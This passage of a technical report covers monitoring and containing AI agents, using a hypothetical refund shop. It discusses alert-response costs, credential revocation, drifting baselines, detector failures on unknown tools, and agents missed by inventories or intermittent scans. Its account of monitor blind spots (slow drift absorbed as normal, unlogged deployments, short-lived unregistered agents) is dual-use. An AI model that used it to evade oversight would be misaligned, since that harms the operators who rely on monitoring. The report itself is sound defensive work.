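The shop can respond to an alert at five levels. It can log the alert for later, or ask a person to review it now. It can reduce the agent's permissions, for instance by requiring approval for refunds above $50. It can pause the agent and let staff handle the claims. Finally, it can isolate the agent by pausing it and revoking its credentials (the keys and passwords that give it access to other systems).

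Stronger responses prevent more harm but make false alarms more expensive. If p is the probability that the alert is real,

expected cost = cost of responding + p × further loss if the alert is real

Here are invented figures for a hijacked refund agent.

| Response | Cost of responding | Further loss if real | Worthwhile if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | $0 | $10,000 | – |
| Ask a person | $5 | $5,000 | 0.1% |
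| Reduce permissions | $65 | $2,000 | 2% |
| Pause | $265 | $1,000 | 20% |
| Isolate | $865 | $0 | 60% |

The last column is the extra cost of each response divided by the extra loss it prevents, compared with the row above. Pausing costs $200 more than reducing permissions and prevents another $1,000 of loss if the alert is real, so it is worthwhile if p is above 200/1,000, or 20%. For an alert with a 5% chance of being real, reducing permissions has the lowest expected cost, at $165, compared with $255 for asking a person and $315 for pausing.

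The company in the earlier example has 100,000 sessions a day, in which its monitor raises about 1,000 false alerts and 9 real ones. At these prices, asking a person about every alert would cost about $5,000 a day and prevent $45,000 of losses. Pausing an agent after every alert would cost about $267,000 a day and prevent only $81,000 of losses.

The company therefore needs a higher threshold for each stronger response. Suppose a higher threshold still catches 5 of the 10 daily problems. If at least a fifth of pauses must be justified, the company can allow at most 20 false pauses a day, a false-positive rate of 0.02%. If at least 60% of isolations must be justified, it can allow at most three false isolations a day, a rate of 0.003%.

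These rates are averages over all alerts above a threshold, and an alert just above it is usually less likely to be real. It would be better to group past alerts by score and check what share of each group was real.

The probability that an alert is real also changes as the reviewer learns more. A 5% chance justifies a temporary limit on refunds. If the reviewer then finds instructions to the agent in the customer's message, the chance may be well above 60%, and the shop should isolate the agent.

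### Isolating an agent and keeping the evidence

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), publishes a procedure for the last step. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* is a vendor's recommendation, built around its own products, but most of the procedure would work elsewhere:

1. Copy the agent's current memory, active sessions and pending operations to separate storage.
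2. Revoke its credentials by attaching a rule to its account that denies every action. The account itself remains, so investigators can examine it.
3. Notify the other programs that depend on the agent, so that they switch to a safe alternative. At the refund shop, new claims would go to staff.

An operator who shuts the agent down before saving its memory may lose whatever was in it. Stopping the agent without revoking its credentials is also a mistake, since somebody could restart it with the same permissions. AWS recommends that more than one person approve the agent's return to work, and that operators test the procedure every quarter.

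Copying first lets the agent keep acting until the copy is complete. An agent that issues refunds could send several in that time, so the shop should probably block refunds before copying.

AWS wants the whole sequence to run automatically once an anomaly exceeds a set severity, because an agent could otherwise do damage for hours while people decide. But AWS gives no false-alarm rates for such a trigger. Given the refund shop's costs, automatic isolation makes sense only for types of alert that have proved real more than 60% of the time. For other alerts, the shop could automate the limit on refunds and let a person decide whether to isolate the agent.

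### Learning from reviewed alerts

Each review gives the shop a labelled example for training a classifier, and the verdicts show how often alerts with a given score are real. Snowflake requires a reason for every verdict and keeps earlier verdicts when a reviewer adds a new one. This history should help when a later incident shows that somebody wrongly closed an alert.

False alerts can improve the baseline, but adding them to the calibration set without ordinary sessions raises the threshold too far. Suppose the shop has 999 calibration sessions, a target false-positive rate of 1%, and 99 false alerts from the past month. If it adds all 99, about a tenth of the set will be sessions with very high scores. The threshold for the top 1% then rises until the monitor flags only about 0.1% of normal sessions, and it misses more real problems. The shop should therefore also add ordinary unflagged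 sessions in their usual proportion, about 99 for every false alert.

A more serious bias arises because staff rarely read sessions that the monitor passes. In the month that the shop checked by hand, its monitor caught 90 of 100 real problems. In a normal month, staff would read the alerts, find the 90 and have no record of the other 10. They would also see many false alerts, which are a reason to raise the threshold, but hardly any missed problems, which are a reason to lower it. A monitor tuned on these reviews will tend to raise fewer alerts and miss more problems.

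Random checks of unflagged sessions correct the bias in principle, but they are slow. If staff read 1 in 100 unflagged sessions, they would find one of those missed problems about every ten months. In its trials with engineers and security testers, Snowflake had three reasoning models read every trace, including those the detector had passed, and sent people the cases where the models disagreed. This covers far more sessions, but it can't reveal a problem that all three models miss.

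Customers and staff also report cases that the monitor missed. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services. The shop should trace each complaint and disputed payment back to its session and record whether the monitor had raised an alert.

### Ranking alarms without labels

Reviewing alerts is slow, so it would help to know which ones are probably false. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, rank alarms using only a few sessions already confirmed as safe. Positive-unlabeled learning trains a model on known examples of one class and an unlabelled mix of both classes. Here the known examples are the safe sessions, and the unlabelled ones are the alarms.

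The known examples of safe sessions are ones the monitor passed, such as a $35 refund for a kettle. The false alarms are safe sessions that it flagged, such as the television refund. A model trained only to separate the known examples from the alarms will therefore make the same mistakes as the monitor and classify these safe sessions as dangerous.

To get around this, the method trains a classifier to separate known safe sessions from the alarms. It then shifts the numerical representations of the safe sessions towards the classifier's boundary, so that they look more like sessions the monitor might flag. It relies less on shifts that seem doubtful.

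Next, the method trains a model to rank safe sessions above alarms, with a smaller penalty for alarms that already look safe. Models trained from different random starting points give different rankings, so the method takes each alarm's median rank across three models and trains a single model to reproduce that order. Finally, it adjusts the ranking using similarities among the safe sessions and among the alarms.

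Yan and colleagues tested the method on 510 alarms from three existing safety monitors, which were not learned baselines. Of these alarms, 239 were false, with the share ranging from 39.4% to 57.9% across the four combinations of monitor and dataset. For each combination, the method used 40 confirmed safe sessions and no labels for the alarms.

| Ranking by | False alarms in the top 27 | False alarms in the top 104 |
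|---|---|---|
| The monitor's own score | 12 | 50 |
| One-class SVM trained on the safe sessions | 14 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 18 | 50 |
| PULDA, the strongest earlier method | 17 | 53 |
| Yan and colleagues | 23 | 65 |

Ranking alerts by the monitors' own scores was no better than a random order, which would put about 13 false alarms in the top 27 and 49 in the top 104. The new ranking was clearly better, but its average AUROC was only 0.617. The judge in this comparison is a small, older model, and a stronger one might do better.

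The ranking can help plan reviews but is far too unreliable to justify dismissing alarms. About 4 of the top 27 alarms and 39 of the top 104 were genuine. In a larger test, 638 of 4,054 alarms were false. The top 5% of the ranking, about 200 alarms, contained 94 false ones, compared with 66 for PULDA. That is a large improvement, but more than half of those alarms were still genuine. Yan and colleagues intend the ranking for human reviewers, and it does not change the monitor's decisions.

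All of these alarms came from benchmarks, where unsafe sessions are common. The method also needs fresh statistics for every new batch of alarms, so it suits weekly audits better than immediate decisions about whether to pause an agent. A reviewer looking for attacks should start from the bottom of the list.

### What institutions ask for

There is little official guidance on responding to alerts, as participants in the NIST workshops told Rao and colleagues. In slides for a workshop on incident response, NIST proposes two lines of work. One would update cybersecurity practice for attacks on AI, which could cover a hijacked refund agent. The other would cover misuse and malfunction, with a focus on national security and public safety, so an agent that overpays by $2 is unlikely to be a priority.

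In a workshop paper, Sidhu and colleagues recommend that operators define and document how many false positives and false negatives they will tolerate, and record how many occur. The refund shop might set a limit of 100 false alerts and 10 missed problems a month. Staff can count false alerts as they review them, but they will undercount missed problems unless they also check unflagged sessions. Sidhu and colleagues would also let operators suppress repeated alerts, provided that the rules can be audited and never hide severe alerts or new kinds of anomaly.

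The European Union's AI Act imposes duties mainly on providers of high-risk systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the text as amended in July 2026. The Act defines a post-market monitoring system as all the activities by which a provider collects and reviews experience of its AI systems in use, to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. The definition doesn't mention learned baselines, so a provider could use a learned baseline alongside rules, judges and customer complaints.

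A refund agent is unlikely to count as high-risk. It probably would if it also assessed whether customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, since Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) lists credit assessment of individuals as high-risk. The provider would usually be the software company that sells the agent under its own name.

Providers also have to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days otherwise. Discrimination by ethnicity in a credit agent's decisions might qualify as a serious incident, but a single $900 refund is unlikely to qualify.

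The July 2026 amendments to the EU AI Act postponed many of its high-risk rules. The postponed rules now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, for systems listed in Annex III (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems embedded in products (Leaseurope).

The monitoring duties may apply sooner to some products. *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker, lists monitoring and incident reporting as applicable since 2 August 2026 to AI covered by the product laws in Section A of Annex I. The postponement may apply only to the Act's design and operating requirements, which are in a different chapter from the monitoring duties. A company that sells AI inside such a product should check the legal text before assuming it has until 2028.

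## Keeping the baseline valid as the system changes

The refund shop set its threshold using sessions from March. By December the agent may run on a newer model, issue store credit and serve Christmas shoppers, so the March baseline would flag a lot of ordinary work. The shop could instead update the baseline as the agent's behaviour changes, but then the baseline could also adapt to a fault and treat it as normal.

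### Why a baseline expires

| What changes | Example at the refund shop | Does the shop know in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider installs a new version | Only if the provider announces it |
| Instructions | A manager drops the requirement for a photograph | Yes |
| Tools | The agent can now issue store credit | Yes |
| Users | The shop starts selling in France | Partly |
| Outside services | The courier changes its tracking messages | Rarely |

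A new model can change all of an agent's usual behavior at once, and the provider may keep the same model name. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an effect that appeared in all eight runs with GPT-4o in May 2026 and in none of eight identical runs in June, although both sets requested the same dated version. The paper infers a silent update from this one case. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes developers who noticed in March 2023 that GPT-4 was following instructions differently. No monitoring alert had fired, and forum posts revealed the change about a week after it began. Daily tests with fixed prompts might have caught it sooner.

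An agent's behaviour can change just because its instructions get longer. *Evaluation Blindness* lists this as a separate cause, because output gets worse as prompts fill the model's context window. A shop that keeps adding paragraphs to its refund policy could see this effect even if it never changes an existing rule.

*Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) tests eight kinds of change in outside services that can break an agent's stored instructions for a task, including a new web address, a different login method and a new data format. It also includes 107 real changes from sources such as package registries and changelogs. If the courier renames a field, the refund agent might repeat its lookup several times and take nine steps instead of four. An alert about those longer sessions would be useful, and the shop shouldn't add them to the baseline until somebody has fixed the lookup.

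### Changes the shop can announce

The shop can give the monitor the date of each planned change. A reviewer who finds 300 alerts on June 1 can then see that the store-credit tool went live that morning.

The shop can also test a change before it reaches customers. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes a procedure for new model versions. The operator defines which failures are unacceptable, groups test requests by risk, runs each request several times and compares each group's results with a limit. One group for the refund agent might be claims over $500, which the agent must always pass to a person.

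*RADE* (2026) adds a simple measure of how much an update changes:

D = P(g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x))

Here x is a random request and g is the outcome each version chooses, such as refund, refuse or escalate. If the shop runs 500 stored requests through both versions and 30 end differently, D is about 6%. Staff can then read those 30 requests to judge the update, since the new version may have corrected old mistakes. Models also answer partly at random, so the shop should run the old version twice for comparison. If 25 outcomes differ between those two runs, the update may have changed very little.

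D doesn't count any change within an outcome, such as when both versions approve a refund but the new one pays $42 instead of $40. *RADE* therefore recommends scoring correctness separately and testing on a fresh set of requests as well as the stored ones.

### How often tools change without notice

*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly tested public tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. The tests covered only servers (programs that offer tools through MCP) that needed no access key, and only tools that read data. Two of the 18 servers failed to start, leaving 16 servers and 59 tools.

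The team sent each tool a set of test calls three times to measure how much its responses normally varied. They repeated the same calls eleven times, first after one day and last after 77. Before comparing responses, they removed fields that always vary, such as timestamps. A tool counted as changed only if its new responses differed from the original ones by more than the original ones differed from each other. Without this allowance for normal variation, 12 tools would have counted as changed after one day.

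By this measure, seven of the 59 tools (12%) changed. A distance of 0 means the responses matched the originals, and 1 is the maximum.

| Tools | When the change appeared | Distance | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weather tools | Day 1 | 0.23 to 1.00 | New weather data |
| One documentation recommender | Day 1 | 0.10, rising to 1.00 by day 55 | Probably the service behind it |
| Three file and reference tools | Day 22 | 0.80 to 1.00 | Reinstallation changed the error messages |

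The researchers excluded three of the ten tools in the raw count. Two belonged to a test program that had never returned a proper response. The third listed the folders it could open, and its answer changed because somebody had renamed something on the researchers' computer.

The version numbers of all 16 servers stayed the same, so a team that monitored only version numbers would have missed all seven changes. The servers in the third group depended on another piece of software without pinning its version, and reinstalling the servers probably brought in a different version of that software.

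The 12% figure is a rough guide to how often an operator's own tools might change. Weather tools are supposed to return new data, so only four tools changed unexpectedly. But ten of the tools counted as stable had answered every test call with an error, which would hide most changes in how they work. The sample also leaves out tools that need a login or can write data, such as a refund tool.

A much larger study covers the public descriptions of tools but not their behaviour. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed 19,099 servers in the official MCP registry for 89 days. Within 30 days, 11.9% of the records changed in some way, and 3.3% of the descriptions changed.

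Extrapolating from the daily rate would have given an estimate three times too high. On a typical day, 1.47% of records changed. If those changes had fallen on servers at random, about 36% of servers (1 − 0.9853^30) would have changed within 30 days. The real figure was lower because the same servers kept changing, with the most active 5% producing 61% of all changes.

When Bharti simulated rechecking the most changeable 5% of servers, this found only about 20% of the already known servers whose descriptions changed next. Most of the servers this missed had no history of changes. Bharti instead recommends storing a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, and rechecking a description whenever its hash changes, with periodic checks of the whole registry. The refund shop could do the same for its tools' descriptions, but it would also need test calls like Chen's to notice a change in the tools'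 behaviour.

### What new tools do to a detector

A new tool can appear in a much larger share of sessions than of calls. The store-credit tool accounts for 4% of the shop's calls, but if its 2,000 calls a month come from 2,000 different sessions, one session in five contains a tool that isn't in the monitor's baseline. A transition model would give each of those sessions a very high surprise.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* measured how well detectors trained on labelled attacks perform as tool coverage falls. Tool coverage is the share of calls that go to known tools. To lower it, the researchers hid the names of randomly chosen tools in the AgentDrift test traces. They tested the combined and sequence detectors from the rare-attack test, along with one that used only general features, such as session length.

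| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False-positive rate, all known | False-positive rate, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General features | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
| Combined | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 74% |
| Sequence with dropout | 0.943 | 0.794 | 5–7% | 5–7% |

The sequence detector performed best when every tool was known, followed by the combined detector and then the one using general features. This order reversed when no tool was known. The rankings crossed between 78% and 48% coverage, near 50%.

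The reason is that the two detectors that use tool names received inputs that did not appear in training. The sequence detector represents each known tool with a learned list of numbers and gives all unknown tools a single shared list. No training trace contained an unknown tool, so the values in that shared list were never learned. In tests with an entirely new set of tools, the combined detector received a count of zero for every tool it knew. This multiplied its estimated odds of an attack by roughly five to seven, compared with an average mix of tools, whatever the agent had done.

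Dropout largely solves this. During training, the program replaces each tool name with "unknown" 20% of the time, so the detector learns to use the rest of the trace when a name is missing. As the table shows, this did no harm when every tool was known. A team that trains a neural network as its baseline could use the same technique, since it doesn't require labelled attacks.

The 50% figure may not be a general limit. AgentDrift is synthetic, and a similar test on recorded AgentDojo runs did not consistently reproduce the reversal between the combined detector and the general features. A baseline that learns only from normal traces may also respond differently.

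One detector reads each step as text, so it can process an unfamiliar tool name like any other phrase. When a whole domain, such as banking or email, was held out, it still ranked traces well, with AUROCs above 0.90. But its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to between 5% and 11% in three of the five domains, and its recall fell to 35% and 62% in the other two. An operator therefore has to recheck the threshold after a large change, even if the detector handles new tools well.

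Resetting the threshold on 200 unlabelled sessions from the new domain helped only partly. The combined detector still flagged more than a fifth of normal sessions, and the sequence detector's recall fell below 30% when attacks were rare. A new threshold can restore the old number of alerts, but it can't improve how the detectors rank sessions.

### Moving a detector to another setting

The same researchers tested detectors trained on AgentDrift against AgentDojo, which has different tools, tasks and attacks. All scored between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than chance. The same kinds of detector scored between 0.74 and 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo itself, so the AgentDojo traces did contain usable information.

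Unknown tools can't be the whole explanation, because the detector that read the full text and had learned how the AgentDrift traces were written also scored only 0.52. AgentDojo has shortcuts too, since 99.6% of its successful attacks contain at least one of five fixed phrases and none of its normal traces do.

AlignmentCheck, the language-model monitor that compares actions with the user's request, was not trained on either benchmark and reached an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo. An action that doesn't serve the user's request is suspicious in both benchmarks, which may be why the monitor worked without training on them. The score may be inflated because Meta, the monitor's developer, had already evaluated its prompt on AgentDojo. Even with a high AUROC, most of its alerts can still be false when attacks are rare. The monitor also relies on meaningful tool names. When the researchers hid them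 in AgentDrift, its AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.765.

If the refund shop replaces its agent with a very different one, the old baseline will therefore probably be of little use. A judge can monitor the new agent for the first few weeks while a new baseline is being trained, if the new tools have descriptive names like "issue_store_credit" rather than "tool_7".

### Fixed, rolling and versioned baselines

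The shop can choose which period its baseline describes.

| Baseline | Learns from | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | One approved period, such as March | Slow changes add up and become visible | Flags legitimate changes until someone replaces it |
| Rolling | The most recent days or weeks | Follows growth and seasons | Can absorb a slow fault |
| Versioned | Sessions since the last release | Keeps different versions apart | Has little data after each release |

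AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting two to four weeks of data and then using a rolling baseline. It warns that a baseline frozen at deployment "will eventually flag every day as anomalous". It suggests weekly windows for agents that developers are still changing and windows of a month or more for stable ones. AWS gives no measurements to support these lengths, though they seem reasonable starting points.

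Amazon's monitoring service, CloudWatch, works in a similar way. According to AWS's *Using CloudWatch outlier detection* (2026), it learns from up to two weeks of a metric's history and keeps retraining. The customer can choose how quickly it adapts. AWS's *AnomalyDetectorConfiguration* warns that the fast setting makes the model more likely to treat "a real, lasting change as normal".

A versioned baseline starts again whenever the model, instructions or tools change. *Recursive Governance* (2026) sets out a strict form of this for new model versions. The operator suspends the agent, discards the old baseline, and builds and validates a new one before the agent resumes work. This avoids comparing a new model with an old model's behavior, but the refund shop's staff would have to handle about 330 claims a day during the suspension. The new baseline would also have to come from test runs,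 because a suspended agent has no real sessions. For an agent that pays small refunds, keeping it running with a lower refund limit would probably be better.

Frequent releases make versioning harder. If the shop needs four weeks of data and the provider updates the model every two months, the shop will lack a complete baseline for nearly half the year. Versioning also requires the shop to know that something has changed, so an unannounced model update could leave the old baseline in place.

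### When activity grows by 1% a day

Suppose the number of refunds at a shop grows by 1% a day. The shop wants an alarm when refunds reach twice their normal level, so it has to decide what "normal" means.

With a fixed baseline, the alarm fires when 1.01^t = 2, where t is the number of days:

t = ln 2 / ln 1.01 ≈ 70 days

With a rolling baseline, the shop compares each day with the mean of the preceding 30 days. That mean grows too. Once growth has lasted 30 days, the ratio of today's refunds to the mean is

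30 × 0.01 / (1 − 1.01^−30) ≈ 1.16

The ratio doesn't depend on t, so it stays at 1.16 for as long as the growth continues.

| Day | Refunds compared with day 0 | Refunds compared with the preceding 30-day mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| 70 | 2.01 | 1.16 |
| 180 | 6.00 | 1.16 |
| 365 | 37.8 | 1.16 |

After a year, the agent pays nearly 38 times as many refunds as at the start. The rolling alarm has never fired because it triggers only when growth exceeds about 5.2% a day.

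A shorter window makes this worse. With a seven-day mean, refunds stay only 4% above the baseline. With the 90-day slow window that Sharif recommends in AEBA, they stay 52% above it. This growth would trigger an alarm set at twice the mean only if the window were at least 159 days long.

The fixed baseline isn't always better, since refunds may be growing because the shop is getting more popular. In that case, the alarm on day 70 is false, and it will fire every day afterwards until somebody changes the baseline. The shop could avoid some of these alarms by monitoring refunds per order instead of total refunds. That ratio stays level if orders grow as fast as refunds, but growing fraud would push it up.

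CUSUM, the running total of small deviations, could detect this growth well before day 70 if the shop compares each day with a fixed average. But it relies on ordinary variation staying much the same over time. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026), which studied agents that predict how their environment will respond, CUSUM had a false-positive rate above 95% even without drift, because the prediction errors were not steady. Those agents did not use language models, but a shop whose sales vary with the season could have a similar problem.

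### Keeping a fixed reference beside the rolling baseline

The shop can use a rolling baseline to detect sudden changes and compare that baseline with a fixed reference to detect slow ones. With growth of 1% a day, the 30-day mean reaches twice its original level after about 85 days. An alarm on the mean at that level fires later than the fixed alarm, but a single busy day is much less likely to set it off. When it fires, someone has to decide whether the growth is legitimate and, if so, set a new reference.

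*MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to catch a "rug pull", in which a tool behaves well until agents trust it and then turns malicious. The system stores the tool's early calls as a baseline and regularly has a language model compare them with recent ones. It also tests each tool before use and restricts what the tool can do while it runs. In tests with six language models, the whole system stopped 79% to 98% of rug pulls, depending on the model. The comparison with early calls accounted for 1% to 27%, so the other defenses stopped most of them.

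The same system wrongly rejected 2% to 29% of harmless servers on average, again depending on the model. The higher rate would seriously inconvenience an organization that depends on a few outside tools.

A shop that uses a judge also needs a fixed reference for the judge, since the provider can change the underlying model. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes keeping a set of examples with human verdicts and regularly having the judge rescore some of them. If the judge starts giving the refund agent worse scores but still scores the fixed examples as before, the agent or its customers have probably changed. If the scores on the fixed examples move as well, the judge has changed. The shop must pay for the extra calls and the original human verdicts.

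### Approving updates to the baseline

Operators can require approval for each new version of the baseline instead of letting it update automatically. Wang built such a check into Nautilus Compass. Users label alerts as true or false, the program generates a revised set of reference sentences, and an evaluation compares the old and revised sets before the change takes effect.

The refund shop could store 100 confirmed problems and 1,000 normal sessions for the same purpose. If the old baseline catches 90 of the problems and the proposed one catches 78, someone should find out why before accepting the new baseline. These checks take staff time, and weekly updates would mean 52 approvals a year. The stored problems are also of little use for testing whether a baseline catches new kinds of fault.

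Reviewers can still miss a slow change if they compare each new baseline only with the previous one. Activity that grows 1% a day rises only about 7% a week, which looks harmless, but it doubles in ten weeks. Reviewers should therefore also compare the proposed baseline with the fixed reference.

### Running two baselines after a release

After a release, the shop can keep running the old baseline while it trains the new one. Together they give more information than either does alone.

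| Old baseline | New baseline | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | No alert | The release changed the agent's usual behaviour |
| No alert | Alert | The agent has returned to a habit it had mostly dropped, or the new baseline has too little data |
| Alert | Alert | The session is unusual for both versions |

Suppose a new model skips the policy check in 30% of sessions. A baseline trained only on the new model's sessions will treat the skips as normal, while the old baseline will flag them. Because these alerts have one cause, staff can group them and decide once whether the new behaviour is acceptable.

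Running both baselines doubles the work of scoring and can nearly double the false alerts. If each has a false-positive rate of 1%, up to 2% of normal sessions will trigger at least one alert, and far more will if the release has changed the agent's behavior. The new baseline also needs time, because a threshold of 1% requires at least 99 calibration sessions. The shop collects that many in a few hours, but those hours won't include a weekend or the end of the month. The shop should set a date for retiring the old baseline, or staff will keep reading alerts about changes they have already accepted.

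### Leaving unresolved alerts out of training

A rolling baseline can learn to treat an attack as normal before anyone has investigated it. AWS tells CloudWatch customers that if a metric spiked in the previous 14 days, the model's expected range may include the spike.

For example, suppose the shop normally pays 100 refunds a day with a standard deviation of 10, and a simple monitor raises an alert above a limit of the mean plus three standard deviations, or 130. A fraud then pushes one day's total to 400. If that day stays in the 14-day window, the mean rises to 121, the standard deviation to 78 and the limit to about 355. A second fraud that pushed a day's total to 350 would raise no alert.

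The shop should therefore keep flagged sessions out of training until someone has reviewed them. CloudWatch can exclude at most ten periods per detector, such as the day of the fraud or a deployment, and excluding a whole day also discards that day's ordinary sessions. CloudWatch can also filter out extreme values automatically, though AWS warns that the strictest setting may suppress legitimate spikes.

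Excluding flagged sessions until staff review them raises the false alert rate if the reviews don't happen. Suppose the first month's threshold flags the highest-scoring 1% of normal sessions, and the shop sets each later threshold to flag the top 1% of the previous month's unflagged sessions. The second threshold then flags about 2% of all normal sessions, because the first month's highest scores are missing from the data. The third flags about 3%, and the twelfth flags 1 − 0.99^12, or about 11%. To prevent this, staff have to return false alerts to the data once they have resolved them. If they can't review every alert, they could review a random sample and give each confirmed false alert more weight, so that it also represents the false alerts nobody reviewed.

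## What baseline monitors do not see

The refund shop now has a monitor with a tested threshold, and staff who review the alerts and keep the baseline up to date. The monitor could still miss most of the harm that AI systems do at the shop. Monitoring coverage is the share of deployments, actions and kinds of failure that a monitor can observe. It depends on which deployments the monitor watches, which of their actions the logs record, and which failures look unusual.

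Gaps in coverage multiply. Suppose half of a company's problems occur in deployments that the monitor watches. For 80% of those, the logs include the action that went wrong, and 60% of the logged problems look different from normal work. If the monitor flags 90% of the problems that look different, the share it flags overall is

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.216

or about 22%. A test on complete traces of unusual failures would measure only the 90%. Raising that figure to 100% would bring the total to 24%, while connecting the remaining deployments could double it to 43%.

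### Which deployments the monitor watches

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, which scans agents' traffic and has a language model read the outliers, covers only agents that run on Google's Agent Runtime and use the Python version of its development kit. The agent's logs and traces must be in US storage, in the same region, and include the contents of prompts and responses. The scanner also needs permission to read them, and the agent must already be producing data.

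The service automatically detects an agent that meets these conditions, but doesn't analyse it until the customer turns on analysis for that agent. An agent that fails any condition doesn't appear in the list. The list for a shop with four agents might look like this.

| Agent | In the list? | Analysed? |
|---|---|---|
| Refund agent, switched on | Yes | Yes |
| Stock agent, never switched on | Yes | No |
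| Refund agent for France, with logs stored in Europe | No | No |
| Marketing assistant that runs on another company's platform | No | No |

A manager who relied on this list would think the service analyses half of the shop's agents, when it analyses a quarter. The conditions are mostly reasonable, since no monitor can learn from an agent that produces no data, and Google may relax some of them after the preview. But the shop needs an inventory of its agents from a source other than the monitor.

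Companies seem to overestimate how complete their inventories are. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, 68% of respondents reported high confidence in their visibility into AI agents, yet 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. If both figures cover the same respondents, at least half were confident even though they had found unknown agents. Half of respondents said unknown agents most often turned up in internal automation or scripts, which is roughly where an agent that one employee built for one task would be.

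### Agents that nobody registered

An employee can connect an agent to a work email account in a few minutes without telling anyone. In the Help Net Security interview *AI agent detection signals that still work when agents look human* (2026), Zohaib Ahmed, who runs the security vendor Resemble AI, says that such an agent uses the employee's credentials, so in most logs its activity just looks like that of a very busy person.

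Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, asked whether a company can find these agents on its Windows computers. Their main argument is that behaviour alone can't identify an agent. They describe a running program by its behaviour, β, and its identity, ι. Behaviour covers the processes the program starts and the number and timing of its connections. Identity covers names, such as the software's publisher or the web service it contacts. Two programs a and b are behavioural twins if

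β(a) = β(b) but ι(a) ≠ ι(b)

An AI agent could be a script that requests instructions from a language model every five seconds and runs commands on the computer. An ordinary script might contact a public index of software packages just as often and run the same commands. A detector that ignores the name of the service gives both scripts the same result, so it must either flag both or miss the agent.

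Canale and Soulis tested this on one workstation with 12 artificial agents and nine harmless workloads, three of them closely matched to the agents. Two simple behavioural rules flagged any program that had an encrypted web connection and had started a command shell, though one of the rules applied only to general-purpose runtimes such as Python. They compared these rules with their own Agent Detector, which also checks whether the remote service provides a language model and how the software is configured. They ran the test five times and used the majority result.

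| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | Twins flagged, of 3 | Other harmless workloads flagged, of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural rule, runtimes only | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Behavioural rule, any program | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The perfect score in the last row is partly a product of how the test was run. Canale and Soulis changed two of Agent Detector's rules after seeing earlier results on the same workloads, and they say the set is too small to rank detectors. The failure of the behavioural rules is more informative because it follows from the argument, and a learned baseline that recorded only the same features would fail in the same way. A baseline with richer features, such as the delay between a model's answer and the next command, might separate real agents from real scripts, but nobody in this study tried one.

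Agent Detector also misses agents that aren't active when it scans. In one experiment, an agent called its model every ten seconds and closed the connection in between. Scans at random moments found it 15 times out of 40. At that rate, eight hourly scans would find an agent that works all day at least once about 98% of the time, provided the scans are independent. But many homemade scripts run for only a few seconds. An hourly scan has a 1 in 720 chance of falling within a five-second run, so a script that runs once a day could go undetected for about two years. Agent Detector also missed an agent in a Linux environment inside Windows, and one that reached its model through an unfamiliar web address written into its code.

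Agent Detector finds agents but never reads content. A company would know an agent's name and its user, but would still have to connect the agent to a monitor and wait for the monitor to learn a baseline.

Ahmed recommends starting with the records created when employees grant outside applications access to their accounts, and looking for broad permissions that only one person approved. The account's activity can then confirm that an agent is using it, since no employee reads 400 emails in two minutes at 3 a.m. A monitor that had learned the employee's usual behavior could flag this even if nobody knew the agent existed. But if the agent was already running when the monitor learned that behavior, the monitor would treat the agent's activity as normal. Staff may also do company work through personal accounts or on their own devices, as participants told Rao and colleagues, and then the company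 has no activity to compare with a baseline.

### How many companies have baselines for agents

The security vendor Abnormal AI published a survey on this question in November 2026. The company sells behavioural monitoring, so it has an interest in showing that organisations need more of it. According to IT Brew, the respondents were 525 cybersecurity professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees.

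Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior while they’re still defining normal* reports that 76.2% of respondents keep baselines for user sign-ins, but only about half keep them for AI agents. Similar shares keep them for service accounts and for connections between applications. This doesn't mean that the monitors cover half of all agents, because an organisation with a baseline for just one agent could presumably answer yes.

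According to Abnormal AI's press release, 46% of respondents called themselves "not at all effective" at establishing what normal behaviour looks like for agents. About two in five rated their organisations very or extremely effective, which leaves only about 14% in between. IT Brew reports that 43.6% had difficulty defining normal agent behaviour, a figure that may come from a different question.

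Other answers are hard to reconcile with these. IT Brew also reports that 87% of respondents said behavioural baselining was mostly or comprehensively in place, which could be true if they were thinking mainly of baselines for people. But about 72% said they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human accounts than from people, even though fewer of them keep baselines for non-human accounts. These are all self-assessments, so I would rely on the survey for the gap between people and agents, not for how well the baselines work.

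### Which actions the logs record

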